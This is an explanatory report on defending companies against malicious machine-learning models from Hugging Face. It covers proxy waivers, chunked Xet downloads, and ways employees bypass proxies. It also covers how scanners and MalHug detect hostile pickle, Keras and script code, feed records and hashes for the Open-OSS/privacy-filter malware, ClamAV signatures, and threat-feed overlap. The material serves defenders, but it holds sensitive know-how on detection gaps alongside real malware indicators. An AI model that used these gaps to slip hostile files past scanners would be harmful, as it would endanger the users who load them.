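Waivers for models without a record are riskier. Since the version is not in the catalogue yet, the waiver covers the entire package. It ends when the catalogue has analysed the package or after a set period, which is two days by default. The reviewer can choose a period from one day to a maximum of one year. JFrog's regular policies apply again after the analysis, but by then the developer may already have loaded the model.

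JFrog's *CURATION* tells administrators to cancel a waiver by removing the label that marks the exemption and clearing the repository's cache. If they didn't clear the cache, and Curation was not checking cached files, users could presumably still get the copy that came in under the waiver.

Companies can also exempt groups of employees from a policy. If someone belongs to both a group the policy covers and an exempt group, the exemption applies. A security researcher who joins the data science team could therefore keep permission to download malicious samples.

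### One bad file in a repository

The repository `example-org/reader` might contain a pickle file with hostile code and a harmless safetensors copy of the same weights. A proxy could block the whole repository or only the pickle file.

Cloudsmith's stricter policy quarantines the whole package, so one unsafe file makes the others unavailable too. Curation probably does the same if it looks up models by name and version, because all the files in a revision share one record.

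Sonatype divides a Hugging Face repository into components by file format. *Details for Hugging Face support*, Sonatype Nexus Community's documentation for a browser extension, gives PyTorch files as one component and safetensors files as another. Firewall's records fit this pattern, since they end in `pytorch_model`. Firewall could therefore quarantine the pickle version of a model and still serve the safetensors version.

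The division by format may leave a gap. The extension recognises eleven kinds of model file, including GGUF and ONNX, but not Python scripts or `config.json`. If Firewall uses the same categories, it would have no component to list for a model without weights, like the one in JFrog's November 2026 report.

Refusing the whole repository is usually safer when the publisher is the attacker, because the other files come from the same person. It is more disruptive when a well-known publisher has left one suspicious old pickle file among twenty useful files, because users lose access to those too.

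### Models that arrive in pieces

With Xet, the download program on the user's computer assembles each file from parts of bundles. JFrog says Artifactory stores only the parts that users request, not complete bundles.

If a data scientist already has an earlier version of `example-org/reader` and the new version changes 100 megabytes of the weights, the program may request only those 100 megabytes. Artifactory would then never receive the complete 5-gigabyte file, although the data scientist would have it. JFrog does not discuss what this means for blocking, so the consequences below are inferences.

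A lookup by name and commit should still work, because it happens before the transfer. A check against the SHA-256 that Hugging Face publishes should also work, but Artifactory would have to rely on that value because it could not compute the SHA-256 from 100 megabytes of a 5-gigabyte file. Curation's check for changed files might not run, because it requires Artifactory to supply a SHA-256 for the download.

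Scanning at the proxy would be harder too. JFrog says Xray scans model files stored in Artifactory, but if only a few chunks of a pickle are stored, they may not include the hostile instructions. *XRAY* (Janardhana JL, 2022) describes a setting that blocks files Xray has not scanned. If Xray never got a complete file, this setting could block a harmless model indefinitely. Artifactory could avoid both problems by fetching the missing chunks and assembling the file before the scan.

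The timing of the check also matters more with Xet. The program requests chunks by bundle, and a bundle may contain chunks from several models, so the proxy may not be able to identify the model from that request. It therefore has to refuse a listed model earlier, when the user asks for the file by name.

Companies that want the proxy to handle whole files can leave the Xet support checkbox unticked in Artifactory. For download programs without Xet, Hugging Face rebuilds the file on its own servers and sends it in one piece, which the proxy can hash and scan normally. Leaving Xet off gives up some speed, since JFrog reports that repeat downloads are up to 3.7 times faster with it.

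### Downloads that bypass the proxy

A download proxy for Hugging Face covers one route by which a model can enter a company. The table lists some other routes and the products or settings that could block them.

| Route | What can block it |
|---|---|
| Direct download from Hugging Face | Network firewall or web gateway |
| Another model site, such as Kaggle | Network firewall or web gateway; a proxy, if the company has one for that site |
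| Model inside a software package | Proxy for the package registry; endpoint product |
| Email attachment or shared drive | Email filter; endpoint product |
| File that a model's script fetches | Limits on outgoing connections; web gateway; endpoint product if the script saves the file |

An employee can download a model directly from Hugging Face by opening the site in a browser or removing the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting. Sonatype calls this a "shadow download" and saw such downloads rise 32.8 percent during 2024, though its figure covers open-source components generally, not just models. JFrog's command-line tool reduces accidental cases by setting `HF_ENDPOINT` automatically when the user names a repository.

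Stopping deliberate attempts to bypass the proxy requires control of the network. Sonatype's *Best Practice* recommends restricting outgoing connections from the servers that build software, so they must use the proxy. Both vendors also work with web gateways. Sonatype's Firewall can share its verdicts with a Zscaler gateway, and JFrog's Package Traffic Controller catches requests that would otherwise bypass Artifactory. JFrog has setup guides for gateways from Zscaler, Netskope and Cloudflare.

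A firewall rule for huggingface.co alone may not be enough, because the data can come from other servers. *Download via Xet* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, quotes the company's list of nine server names as of 22 July. The person asking had a list that lacked several of them, including the European Xet servers. Blocking huggingface.co matters most, since programs normally go there first. A company that also wants to block the data servers has to keep its list up to date.

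Other sites need their own controls. Artifactory's Hugging Face repositories can connect only to huggingface.co, so a request to Kaggle would not pass through them. Models can also arrive inside ordinary software. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes two Python packages that were disguised as tools for Alibaba's cloud service. Each loaded a PyTorch model with hidden code, which collected information about the computer and sent it to the attacker. These models came from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, so a proxy for Hugging Face could not have blocked them. A proxy for PyPI could have blocked the packages by name once a vendor had listed them.

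An employee could also download a model at home and upload it to the company's private registry. Cloudsmith warns that models uploaded this way lack Hugging Face's verified publisher information. They probably lack its scan results too, in which case a policy that depends on those results would have nothing to check.

The proxy has the least control over what a model does after the download. A script in `example-org/reader` could look harmless when the proxy approves it, then fetch a hostile program from another server a week later. The script can ignore `HF_ENDPOINT` and connect directly, so that request would not pass through the proxy. A web gateway could refuse the connection if it recognised the address, and an endpoint product could block the program when the script saved it to disk. A check on files might miss a program that ran only in memory. Running unfamiliar models on a machine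 without internet access would prevent the fetch, and it would also have stopped the reverse shell in the fake Qwen2 model from reaching its operator.

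## How vendors find malicious models and list them

A proxy can block a malicious model only after someone has found and listed it. Vendors automate most of this work. Their software detects an upload, scans the files, determines whether any code in them is hostile, and writes a record that other products can read. Analysts then look for related models and correct mistakes.

### Learning of a new upload

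Cisco says Hugging Face notifies Cerberus, Cisco's scanning system, when someone updates a model or dataset repository, and Cerberus then scans it. Updates matter as much as new repositories because an owner can add hostile code to a model that has been harmless for years. JFrog instead scans every few hours.

Outsiders can scan only the files they can download, and some publishers restrict access. In July 2024, Zhao and colleagues collected descriptions of 760,999 models but could examine only 705,991 because of these restrictions. An attacker could presumably restrict access to keep some scanners out, though this would also deter victims.

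### Searching files for code

JFrog's scanner first identifies a file's type by checking its first bytes as well as its extension, which helps when the file has a misleading name. It recognises nine types, including PyTorch, Keras's H5 format and GGUF. According to JFrog (2025), it also checks configuration files, which can contain hostile code.

Many tools, like Hugging Face's own scanner, check the functions in a pickle against a list of dangerous ones. Cerberus inspects pickles and also uses a sandbox, an isolated environment where software monitors what a file does when it runs. It reports attempts to run code, control the operating system, contact other computers or hide code, for example by putting one pickle inside another.

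Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, unpacks archives within archives to look for hidden code. Protect AI also runs huntr, a programme that pays outside researchers to report security flaws. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, huntr had about 17,000 members in April 2025 and had produced more than 200 reports on model files in about six months. Protect AI used these reports to improve Guardian. One described a serious flaw in Keras, so Guardian could warn Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public.

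### Deciding whether the code is malicious

By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7 percent of the repositories. JFrog later counted 400 malicious models, less than a hundredth of the number in which Guardian had found issues.

Most of the difference probably comes from definitions. Guardian treats any ability to run code as a risk, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog tries to work out what the code does. Its scanner extracts any code it finds in a model and decompiles it into something close to readable Python. The scanner then converts the code to a standard form, examines how it uses any risky functions, and dismisses the cases that look harmless.

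JFrog illustrates the difference with `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach the function that runs operating-system commands, so simple scanners flag every use. One flagged test file used `getattr` to fetch `forward`, the ordinary function that passes data through a neural network. JFrog's scanner recorded the line of code, its line number and why it was flagged, then dismissed the alert.

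The same method can find threats that a list of dangerous functions misses. The model zpbrent/transfo-xl contained a call to a function from Hugging Face's own `transformers` library. Other scanners marked the model as safe, but the call downloaded and loaded a second model, zpbrent/reuse, which contained the hostile code.

However, JFrog can list a model as malicious even if its code does no damage. It lists MustEr/vgg16_light because loading the model opens the Windows calculator, and an attacker could replace the calculator with something worse. Socket, which scans software packages for malware, made a similar choice when it added Hugging Face models in October 2025. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) shows Socket's result for a llamafile, a single file that combines a model with the program that runs it. The file's startup code creates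 an empty file on the user's computer. Socket acknowledges in its record that this command is harmless but still rates the model as critical malware.

### MalHug's four stages

Vendors publish only outlines of their scanners. Zhao and colleagues give a fuller account of MalHug, the detection system that they ran for more than three months in 2024 on Ant Group's internal mirror of Hugging Face. It has four stages:

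1. MalHug extracts the loading scripts from datasets. A loading script is a Python program that prepares a dataset for use, and at the time it ran automatically when a user loaded the dataset. MalHug searches it for risky functions.
2. It takes model files apart without running them. A PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle inside, so MalHug unpacks the archive and translates the pickle into readable instructions. If any of them can import or call a function, a tool named Fickling reconstructs the code. For Keras models, MalHug decompiles the Lambda layers, which can hold custom Python code.
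3. It follows data through the extracted code, a method known as taint analysis. Many harmless programs read a computer's settings, and many contact a server. A program that reads the settings and sends them to a server may be stealing passwords.
4. It searches the code for known text patterns, such as the commands that open a reverse shell. An attacker can write these as plain text inside a program, where taint analysis might not recognise them.

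In gpt2-elite, the second stage found an entire script passed to a function that runs Python code. MalHug marks TensorFlow models as potentially unsafe if they contain operators that read or write files, but does not analyse them further because these operators cannot directly run system commands. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause false alarms.

The models and datasets took up 179.4 terabytes. The mirror held 705,991 model repositories, but 133,058 of them contained only a README and a settings file. More than half of the model files that the team counted used pickle or a closely related format. Of the 176,386 datasets, 6,578 had loading scripts.

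MalHug's search for risky functions and features produced 4,639 results in models and dataset scripts. About 91 percent were uses of `getattr`, and the team found none of these malicious. This supports JFrog's complaint about simple scanners, though Zhao and colleagues also had their own detection system to promote.

After the later stages and a manual review, the team counted 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Excluding empty repositories, about one model in 6,300 was malicious. The malicious uploads dated from March 2022 to June 2024, with the largest shares in the first half of 2024.

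Not all of them were attacks, and the reviewers' categories included "proof-of-concept", for code that demonstrates a technique without doing harm. Others were clearly hostile, including a script that stole passwords and cookies from Chrome and sent them to a remote server. That script was in a dataset, Besthpz/best, so a list that covered only models would not have included it.

Zhao and colleagues had no reference collection of known malicious models, so they could not measure how many MalHug missed. They compared its features with those of other tools, but not its detection rate. The study is two years old, and Hugging Face now has more than four times as many models. MalHug examined model files and dataset scripts, but Zhao and colleagues describe no check of Python scripts in model repositories. Attackers put hostile code in such scripts in 2026.

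### An example record

Once a vendor decides that a model is malicious, it has to describe the model in a record that other software can use. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, published the details needed for such a record in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

The repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied almost all of its model card. The card told users to run a file named `start.bat` or `loader.py`. On Windows, `loader.py` fetched a command from a public text-sharing website. The command started a chain of downloads that ended with a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer thinks the attacker inflated the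 number.

HiddenLayer published its findings as an article. The table arranges them as a feed record for `loader.py`.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Open-OSS/privacy-filter on Hugging Face | Lets a proxy refuse the model by name |
| Revision | Not given | Would show which saved state contained the file |
| File | `loader.py` | Shows which file is harmful |
| SHA-256 | `6db01158b044f178c45754666e2cbc0365f394e953fbf99ec34aa5304d5b79b1` | Identifies exact copies under any name |
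| Threat | Downloads and runs a program that steals passwords | Helps analysts decide how urgently to respond |
| Network address | `api.eth-fastscan[.]org` | Lets a firewall block the later downloads |
| Related files | `start.bat`, `update.bat` and the final program, each with a SHA-256 | Lets endpoint products block other parts of the attack |
| Trace on the computer | A scheduled task whose name starts with `MicrosoftEdgeUpdateTaskCore` | Helps find computers where the program has run |
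| Date found | 7 May 2026 | Shows which downloads to investigate first |
| Status | Removed by Hugging Face | Explains why the original page is gone |
| Source | HiddenLayer | Shows whom to contact about a mistake |

Analysts put brackets around the dot in a harmful address so that nobody opens it by accident. A product that reads the record must remove the brackets.

The record includes the network address because the hash of `loader.py` covers only the start of the attack. The attacker could change the command on the text-sharing site without changing the repository, so the same `loader.py` could deliver a different program. HiddenLayer says that `update.bat` varied over time but lists only one hash for it, so the other versions would not match. A firewall that blocked the address would stop every version until the attacker moved to a new address.

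Vendors use different fields to describe malicious models. JFrog's *Machine Learning Model Threat Categories* lists short codes for types of threat, such as PYTORCH-MALCODE for a PyTorch model that contains malicious code. A Socket record for the model fra0599/tensorflow-injection includes the repository, the commit ID, the names of two harmful files, a severity rating and a written explanation. It also includes an action, "error", which comes from the customer's policy. The record lists the model's missing licence too, which the policy is set to ignore.

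A proxy could use Socket's record to refuse that revision, but the record has no file hash, so an email filter could not use it to recognise the same file as an attachment. HiddenLayer's article has the hashes but no commit ID. Records for ordinary software packages are sometimes more complete. For example, OSV, a public database of flaws and malicious packages, has a record, *MAL-2026-6489*, for a Python package named extra-huggingface. It gives the package file's name and version, three types of hash, a standard code for the weakness and the names of the finders.

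### From one file to an attacker's other uploads

An automated scan usually flags one file or repository. Attackers often upload several, so analysts search for others that share features with it.

The first version of HiddenLayer's notice, from the afternoon of 7 May, warned people who had cloned one repository, and the 8 May version listed seven. HiddenLayer had looked at the 667 accounts that liked Open-OSS/privacy-filter and found that 657 had names in one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits. Some of these accounts also followed the user anthfu.

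The accounts alone would have been weak evidence, since fake accounts often follow unrelated users to look genuine. HiddenLayer then searched its records of Hugging Face and found six repositories from anthfu, whose names resembled those of popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Each had a `loader.py` that did almost the same thing and fetched its command from the same address. This is much stronger evidence that one attacker ran both accounts, or at least that the two shared tools.

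All six had been on Hugging Face since 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer found the first repository. Their `loader.py` had a different SHA-256, so a search for the first file's hash would have missed them. HiddenLayer added the new hash and the six repository names to its list.

HiddenLayer also investigated the network address and found that the server at `api.eth-fastscan[.]org` had offered another malicious program in April. That program contacted a domain that the company Panther had already connected to an attack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked". Different criminals sometimes rent the same servers, so a shared server does not prove that the campaigns' operators work together.

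Similar code can also lead analysts to related models. Zhao and colleagues found ten malicious models from an account called star23. One was named baller10, and its reverse shell resembled the one in baller423/goober2, which JFrog had described earlier. Zhao and colleagues say only that the names suggest a connection. The owner of baller423 might have returned under a new name after the old account disappeared, but anyone who had seen the earlier code could have copied it, and the new models were labeled as being for research.

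Who made the models matters less for a blocklist than for a criminal investigation. A vendor can list all ten of star23's models because each opens a reverse shell. Blocking the whole account requires more care, since that would also block any harmless models there and everything the owner uploads later.

### Publishing and correcting the record

Cisco sends Cerberus's reports to its own products. JFrog's results go into the database that Xray uses, and Hugging Face also displays them for individual files, according to its *Third-party scanner* documentation. Socket's free users can view pages about Hugging Face models, but only enterprise customers can request the records automatically.

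Protect AI launched Insights DB in October 2024 as a public database of its scan reports. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes how the company classifies models as safe, unsafe or suspicious. A visitor who disagrees with a result can select the model and report a threat that the scan missed or wrongly listed. The company can review the report, but the page gives no deadline for a reply.

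Records can also change when another company adds evidence. OSV's *MAL-2025-934* concerns the Python package huggingleg2, not a model. An entry from the analyst kam193 dates from December 2024, and the security company ReversingLabs added its own in March 2026. The record shows when each source last changed its entry, which helps users judge whether it is current.

### Who runs the scanners in 2026

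Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, acquiring Guardian, huntr and Insights DB. It has since moved model scanning into Prisma AIRS, its group of AI security products. On its *Prisma AIRS* page, Palo Alto Networks now calls this part "AI Supply Chain Security" (formerly "AI Model Security"). Hugging Face still uses the name Guardian on its *Third-party scanner* page for Protect AI.

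Cisco still offers model scanning, although its *AI supply chain* page does not name Cerberus. According to the page, Cisco scans every public file on Hugging Face for malware and uses the findings in its security products. The table shows each service's status in 2026.

| Service | Owner | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerberus | Cisco | Scanning continues, with results in several Cisco products |
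| JFrog's model scanner | JFrog | Active in Xray and on Hugging Face |
| Guardian and Insights DB | Palo Alto Networks | Model scanning now belongs to Prisma AIRS |
| Socket's model scanner | Socket | Launched as an experiment in October 2025; unclear whether it still is one |
| MalHug | University researchers and Ant Group | Published research from 2024; unclear whether Ant Group still uses it |

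### What outsiders can check

All of these scanners except MalHug are run by companies that also sell protection against what they find. JFrog's article about its scanner recommends Curation, and Protect AI's report on its first 4.47 million scans mentions automatic blocking for Guardian customers. These sales give the companies reasons to prefer certain definitions, though they do not make the findings wrong. A broad definition gives Protect AI a large number of threats to report, while a narrow one supports JFrog's claim that its customers get fewer false alarms.

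Outsiders can check many individual findings. Hugging Face shows the results of several scanners beside each file, so anyone can see where they disagree. It also has a repository for testing this display, mcpotato/42-eicar-street. Anyone with a copy of a listed file can compute its hash and compare it with the record. Free tools such as Fickling can show the code in a pickle without running it. Zhao and colleagues have published the malicious models and scripts they found.

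A vendor's finding is harder to check after Hugging Face removes the repository, because only people who already have the files can examine them. JFrog shows its decompiled code in its catalogue, which requires a subscription or a free trial. HiddenLayer's finding about anthfu depends partly on its private records of Hugging Face, but other companies with old copies of the repositories could confirm that the two loaders used the same address.

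Claims about totals are the hardest to verify. JFrog says that its scanner removes more than 96 percent of other scanners' false alarms and, in a press release, that it found 25 previously unknown malicious models. JFrog decided which of the other scanners' alerts were false, so an outsider checking the percentage would need the full list of models and JFrog's reason for each decision. Insights DB makes Protect AI's results easier to examine individually, but a reader who counted them would still be using Protect AI's definition of a threat. Nobody can calculate from these figures how many malicious models every scanner has missed.

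## Sharing and merging lists of malicious files

A company that finds a malicious model can protect its own customers as soon as it updates its list, but other companies' customers have to wait until the finding reaches a list their products use. It may get there through a public lookup service, a free antivirus program, an open database, or a blog post that somebody turns into a feed entry.

### The VirusTotal lookup on Hugging Face

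VirusTotal, a Google service, runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus products and keeps the results. According to VirusTotal's *Files*, the service has analysed more than 2 billion files and identifies each one by its SHA-256 hash.

In October 2025, Hugging Face began showing these results on its pages. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), written on behalf of both companies, describes the process. When someone opens a repository or file page, the Hub looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed the file, the Hub shows the stored verdict, sometimes with the number of products that flagged the file or the attack campaign it belongs to. Hugging Face does not send VirusTotal the file's contents. The page also links to the full public report (VirusTotal, 2025).

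xcid and bquintero also write that VirusTotal is continuously scanning every public repository, but the steps they list amount to a lookup. A lookup works well when an attacker uploads ordinary malware, such as a Windows password stealer that has already circulated by email, because somebody has probably submitted the same program to VirusTotal. It finds nothing for a pickle that an attacker made this morning. It would probably also have missed the GGUF models that Düzgün found, at least at first. Even if VirusTotal knew the Windows program hidden at the end of the file, the hash of the whole file would be new.

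Most scripts have only a published Git hash, which VirusTotal's records do not include, so the Hub has to compute an ordinary hash such as SHA-256 before it can look them up.

### Why "no result" does not mean "clean"

If VirusTotal has no record of a file, VirusTotal returns the web error 404, "not found". This means only that it has never analysed that exact file. Even when a record exists, some of the antivirus products may not have examined the file properly:

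| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No record (error 404) | VirusTotal has not analysed this exact file |
| Type unsupported | This antivirus product cannot read this kind of file |
| Timeout or failure | This product did not finish its scan |
| Undetected | This product scanned the file and found nothing |
| Malicious | This product considers the file harmful |

"Undetected" is the only result here that is evidence that a file is safe, and it may be out of date. Each record includes the date of the last analysis, so a reader can tell whether the products have had months of updates since then.

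Large models are especially likely to have no record. The upload limit is 650 megabytes, according to VirusTotal's *Get a URL for uploading large files*, so the 5-gigabyte weights file of `example-org/reader` is too large to upload. Some products time out on much smaller files. VirusTotal recommends uploading the files inside a large bundle separately, and an analyst could extract the small pickle from a PyTorch archive and submit that. But the pickle and the archive have different hashes, so the Hub's lookup for the archive would still find nothing.

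Missing records were common even for ordinary malware. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues searched VirusTotal for hashes from eight threat feeds. VirusTotal had no record of 19 percent of the hashes in one feed and 73 percent in another. The largest feed came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, where companies share threat data. For about half of the hashes sampled from it, VirusTotal had a record but no product had flagged the file. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these threats, such as malicious browser extensions, targeted Facebook specifically and were of little interest to most antivirus companies.

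Malicious models may have the same problem, since few antivirus products were designed to inspect them. Cisco said in 2025 that its engine, ClamAV, was the only one on VirusTotal that detected malicious models. VirusTotal has since announced support for picklescan, safepickle and ModelScan, which specialise in model files. An "undetected" result from before such tools were available is very weak evidence that a pickle is safe.

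### ClamAV's hash and content signatures

Cisco maintains ClamAV, a free antivirus program. Hugging Face had used it for several years before the two companies agreed that Cisco would scan every public file on the site with an updated version. A scan starts at each commit and can take a few minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

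ClamAV recognises threats by signatures, which its users download in a regularly updated database. When Cisco adds a signature for a malicious model, it can protect visitors to Hugging Face, people who check files on VirusTotal and any company that runs ClamAV on its own servers. These companies do not need to buy anything from Cisco.

The simplest signature is a file hash. ClamAV's *File hash signatures* gives the format as the hash, the file's size in bytes and a name for the threat. For `loader.py`, the script that HiddenLayer found in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, an analyst could try this:

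```
6db01158b044f178c45754666e2cbc0365f394e953fbf99ec34aa5304d5b79b1:*:PrivacyFilterLoader:73
```

The asterisk means that the size is unknown, and 73 excludes versions of ClamAV too old to support it. This signature might not work, because the file is a Python script. ClamAV converts text files to another form before it searches them, so its manual advises against using hash signatures for text. The analyst would have to hash the converted version instead. A hash signature for a pickle would not have this problem.

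A content signature describes a sequence of bytes inside the file, with gaps allowed for parts that vary. For example, a pickle that runs a Linux command through Python's `os.system` usually contains the words "posix" and "system", so an analyst could write a signature that requires both. A ClamAV signature can combine up to 64 such patterns and apply only to files of a certain type or size. Version 1.5, released in October 2025, also recognises some kinds of model file, a feature ClamAV (2025) announced with the test version in March.

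The content signature would match every model that uses this method, including ones nobody has examined. It would miss a model that reached the same command through a different function, and it could flag a harmless file that contained both words. A hash signature almost never matches the wrong file, but it covers only one file.

Signatures can also disappear from the database. In December 2025, ClamAV (2025) retired many old signatures to save download costs and memory, which cut its main database from 163 to about 85 megabytes. The team chose which to retire by how often they had matched files in its own and its partners' data over a long period, and it promised to restore any that became useful again. A hash signature for a malicious model with 50 downloads could be retired because it rarely matches, even though the file would still endanger anyone who loaded it.

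### Open databases and model entries

VirusTotal and ClamAV can check a file that someone already has, but a vendor that wants to add other people's findings to its own proxy needs a list of names and versions that it can copy. Such lists exist for software packages, including OSV. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, also runs a public repository of malicious-package reports in OSV's format.

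These databases were designed for packages, and it is unclear whether either has any entries for models in 2026. The extra-huggingface and huggingleg2 records in OSV are for Python packages, despite their names.

STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, can describe any file by its hash, so a STIX feed could carry the SHA-256 of a malicious weights file. An email filter or endpoint product could use the entry, but a proxy that looks up models by name and commit could not. Cisco says Cerberus publishes "standardized threat feeds" but does not name the standard.

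A record that worked for all of these products would need to identify the model in several ways. For `example-org/reader`, it might look like this:

```
registry:        huggingface.co
repository:      example-org/reader
first bad commit: 41c07e...
last bad commit:  none yet
file:            pytorch_model.bin
sha256:          9b1fd2...
git_sha1:        not needed (file is in Git LFS)
size:            5000000000
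runs when:       a program opens the file with torch.load
found by:        Example Security, 3 November 2026
withdrawn:       no
```

A model record differs from a package record mainly because it identifies commits instead of numbered versions. A package record can list versions 1.2 to 1.4 as malicious. Commit IDs don't show the order of commits, so a product has to read the repository's Git history to find the ones between the first bad commit and the last. OSV's format can express such a range for flaws in source code, but if Hugging Face has deleted the repository, only someone with an old copy can read its history. A publisher should therefore list every bad commit while the repository still exists.

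The "runs when" line would help users decide how urgently to respond, since some files run code as soon as the user opens them and others need the user's permission first.

Open records are often less complete than this, even for packages. *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) checked three databases for nine kinds of information, including version, discovery date and indicators. OSV's records had five, GitHub's advisory database had four, and the security company Snyk's database had three. OSV gave exact versions only for recently disclosed packages. Some of its newer records, such as the one for extra-huggingface, are more complete.

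### PackageIntel: turning blog posts into records

Security companies often publish their findings as articles, which a proxy cannot read. Guo and colleagues built PackageIntel, which uses a language model to convert these articles into database records. It covers npm and PyPI packages, not machine-learning models.

To find good sources, the team searched Google for the names of 4,335 known malicious packages with words such as "malware" and "security". They sorted the results by website, removed irrelevant sites and those that mainly reprinted other people's reports, and kept 21 sources, including security companies, news sites and social media.

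PackageIntel downloads the pages and looks for words that are not in an English dictionary. Attackers often name their packages after popular ones but with a misspelling, so an unknown word may be the name of a malicious package. PackageIntel gives the page and these words to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which extracts details such as package names, versions and dates. GPT-4 then matches each detail to the right package and checks its answers against the page.

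When sources disagree about a detail, such as the version, PackageIntel uses the most common value, or the most recently collected one if there is a tie. It keeps the earliest discovery date and all of the indicators. People check the merged records afterwards. Voting helps only if the sources did their own research, because three websites that copied one company's mistake would outvote a fourth that had examined the package.

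The team collected 20,692 malicious packages, about 950 of which came only from existing databases. They checked PackageIntel's accuracy by hand on 250 pages. It found 86.4 percent of the details on those pages, and 92.9 percent of the details it extracted were correct. It correctly identified which details belonged together 98.6 percent of the time. When the team instead asked GPT-4 for everything in one step, without examples, only 78 percent of the extracted details were correct. Processing all the pages cost $1,942, or 9.4 cents per package.

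An accuracy of 92.9 percent is good enough for research but risky for automatic blocking, because articles about malicious packages usually also name the legitimate packages the malicious ones imitate. If the language model confused the two, a proxy could block a popular package for all its users.

PackageIntel often had an earlier date for a package than other databases did:

| Compared with | npm packages | PyPI packages |
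|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Earlier for 76.6 percent, mostly by more than 100 days | Earlier for 70.3 percent, mostly by more than a week |
| OSV | Same date for over 86 percent, earlier for 171 packages | Earlier for 4,487 packages, about half of them by one day |

Guo and colleagues summarise these results as detecting threats "on average 70% earlier", but 70 percent is roughly the share of PyPI packages for which PackageIntel had an earlier date than Snyk, not an amount of time. The lead over OSV was small. The team also collected old articles, so many of PackageIntel's dates are probably the articles' publication dates. In that case, the table shows how long a public finding took to reach Snyk and OSV, not how quickly PackageIntel would add a new one.

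Such delays can affect many downloads. On 24 February 2023, the security company Phylum reported 4,916 malicious PyPI packages, which Snyk added to its database 11 days later. In the meantime, the packages were downloaded nearly 200,000 times, or about 41 times each. Some of these downloads probably came from mirrors and automated tools, so the number of affected people was likely much smaller.

### Applying the method to models

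The same approach should work for models, since companies such as HiddenLayer also publish their findings as articles, but the search for candidate names would have to change. PackageIntel's method could overlook Open-OSS/privacy-filter because "privacy" and "filter" are both in the dictionary. A program could search for the author/model pattern instead, though it would also pick up file paths and the names of genuine models. HiddenLayer's article is a good test because it discusses a malicious model that copies an OpenAI release and has almost the same name.

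At 9.4 cents each, records for the 400 malicious models that JFrog had counted would cost less than $40, and an analyst could check them all by hand in a few days. Missing information is a bigger obstacle than cost. A language model cannot extract a commit ID from an article that omits it, as HiddenLayer's does, so somebody would have to get the ID from Hugging Face before the repository disappeared.

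Models also seem to lack a central source like the ones PackageIntel relied on. GitHub's advisory database supplied more than 85 percent of PackageIntel's npm findings, and Phylum supplied about 80 percent of the PyPI findings.

### How much threat feeds overlap

Studies have mostly found that threat feeds differ from one another. Their lists should be similar if the companies behind them search for the same threats and each find most of them. Li and colleagues compared eight feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. Seven came from a paid service that combines feeds, marked "PA" below. The feeds used different hash functions, so the team converted the hashes to MD5 where they could.

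| Feed | Hashes | Hashes compared | Share found in no other feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB Malware | 944,257 | 944,257 | Over 99.99% |
| PA Malware Indicators | 39,702 | 39,702 | 98.73% |
| PA Analyst | 38,586 | 37,665 | 97.97% |
| PA Twitter Emotet | 1,031 | 960 | 77.29% |
| PA OSINT | 829 | 783 | 71.65% |
| PA Sandbox | 298 | 115 | 95.65% |
| PA Abuse.ch | 267 | 3 | 100% |
| PA Zeus Tracker | 17 | 17 | 100% |

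The team could compare only 20 of the hashes in the two smallest feeds, too few to show much about overlap. The larger feeds provide better evidence. FB Malware had almost a million hashes but still listed hardly any of the files in the other feeds.

Expensive feeds also overlapped little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a part of the market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Over five months, 13 percent of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second vendor's feed, and 1.3 percent of the second vendor's appeared in the first's. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the later listing came more than a month after the earlier one on average, based on only 44 cases.

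### What low overlap says about coverage

Overlap can give a rough estimate of how much each list misses. Imagine that company A has listed 60 malicious models and company B has listed 80, and that 12 models are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 60, or 20 percent. If B found its models independently of A, it has probably found about 20 percent of all malicious models too. The estimated total is:

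total = (60 × 80) / 12 = 400

The two lists together contain 128 different models, so about 272 would be on neither. If the lists had 48 models in common, the estimated total would be 100, and together they would cover 92 of them. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations.

The estimate is too high if the companies look for different things. Two of the feeds in the table each tracked a single malware family, Emotet and Zeus, so there was no reason to expect them to overlap. To account for this, Bouwman and colleagues examined 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track. Even for these groups, the vendors had on average only 2.5 percent of file hashes and 4 percent of domains in common.

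Judging vendors by their file hashes can also understate what they know. Attackers often produce many versions of one program, so two vendors may know the same malware but have different copies of it. Still, a product that blocks by hash won't block a version whose hash is missing from its list.

But if the companies copy from each other, overlap makes their lists look more complete than they are. Guo and colleagues found 10,122 malicious npm packages in all four collections they compared. They attribute this mainly to GitHub's advisory database, which the others use as a source. A package that GitHub missed could easily be absent from the rest.

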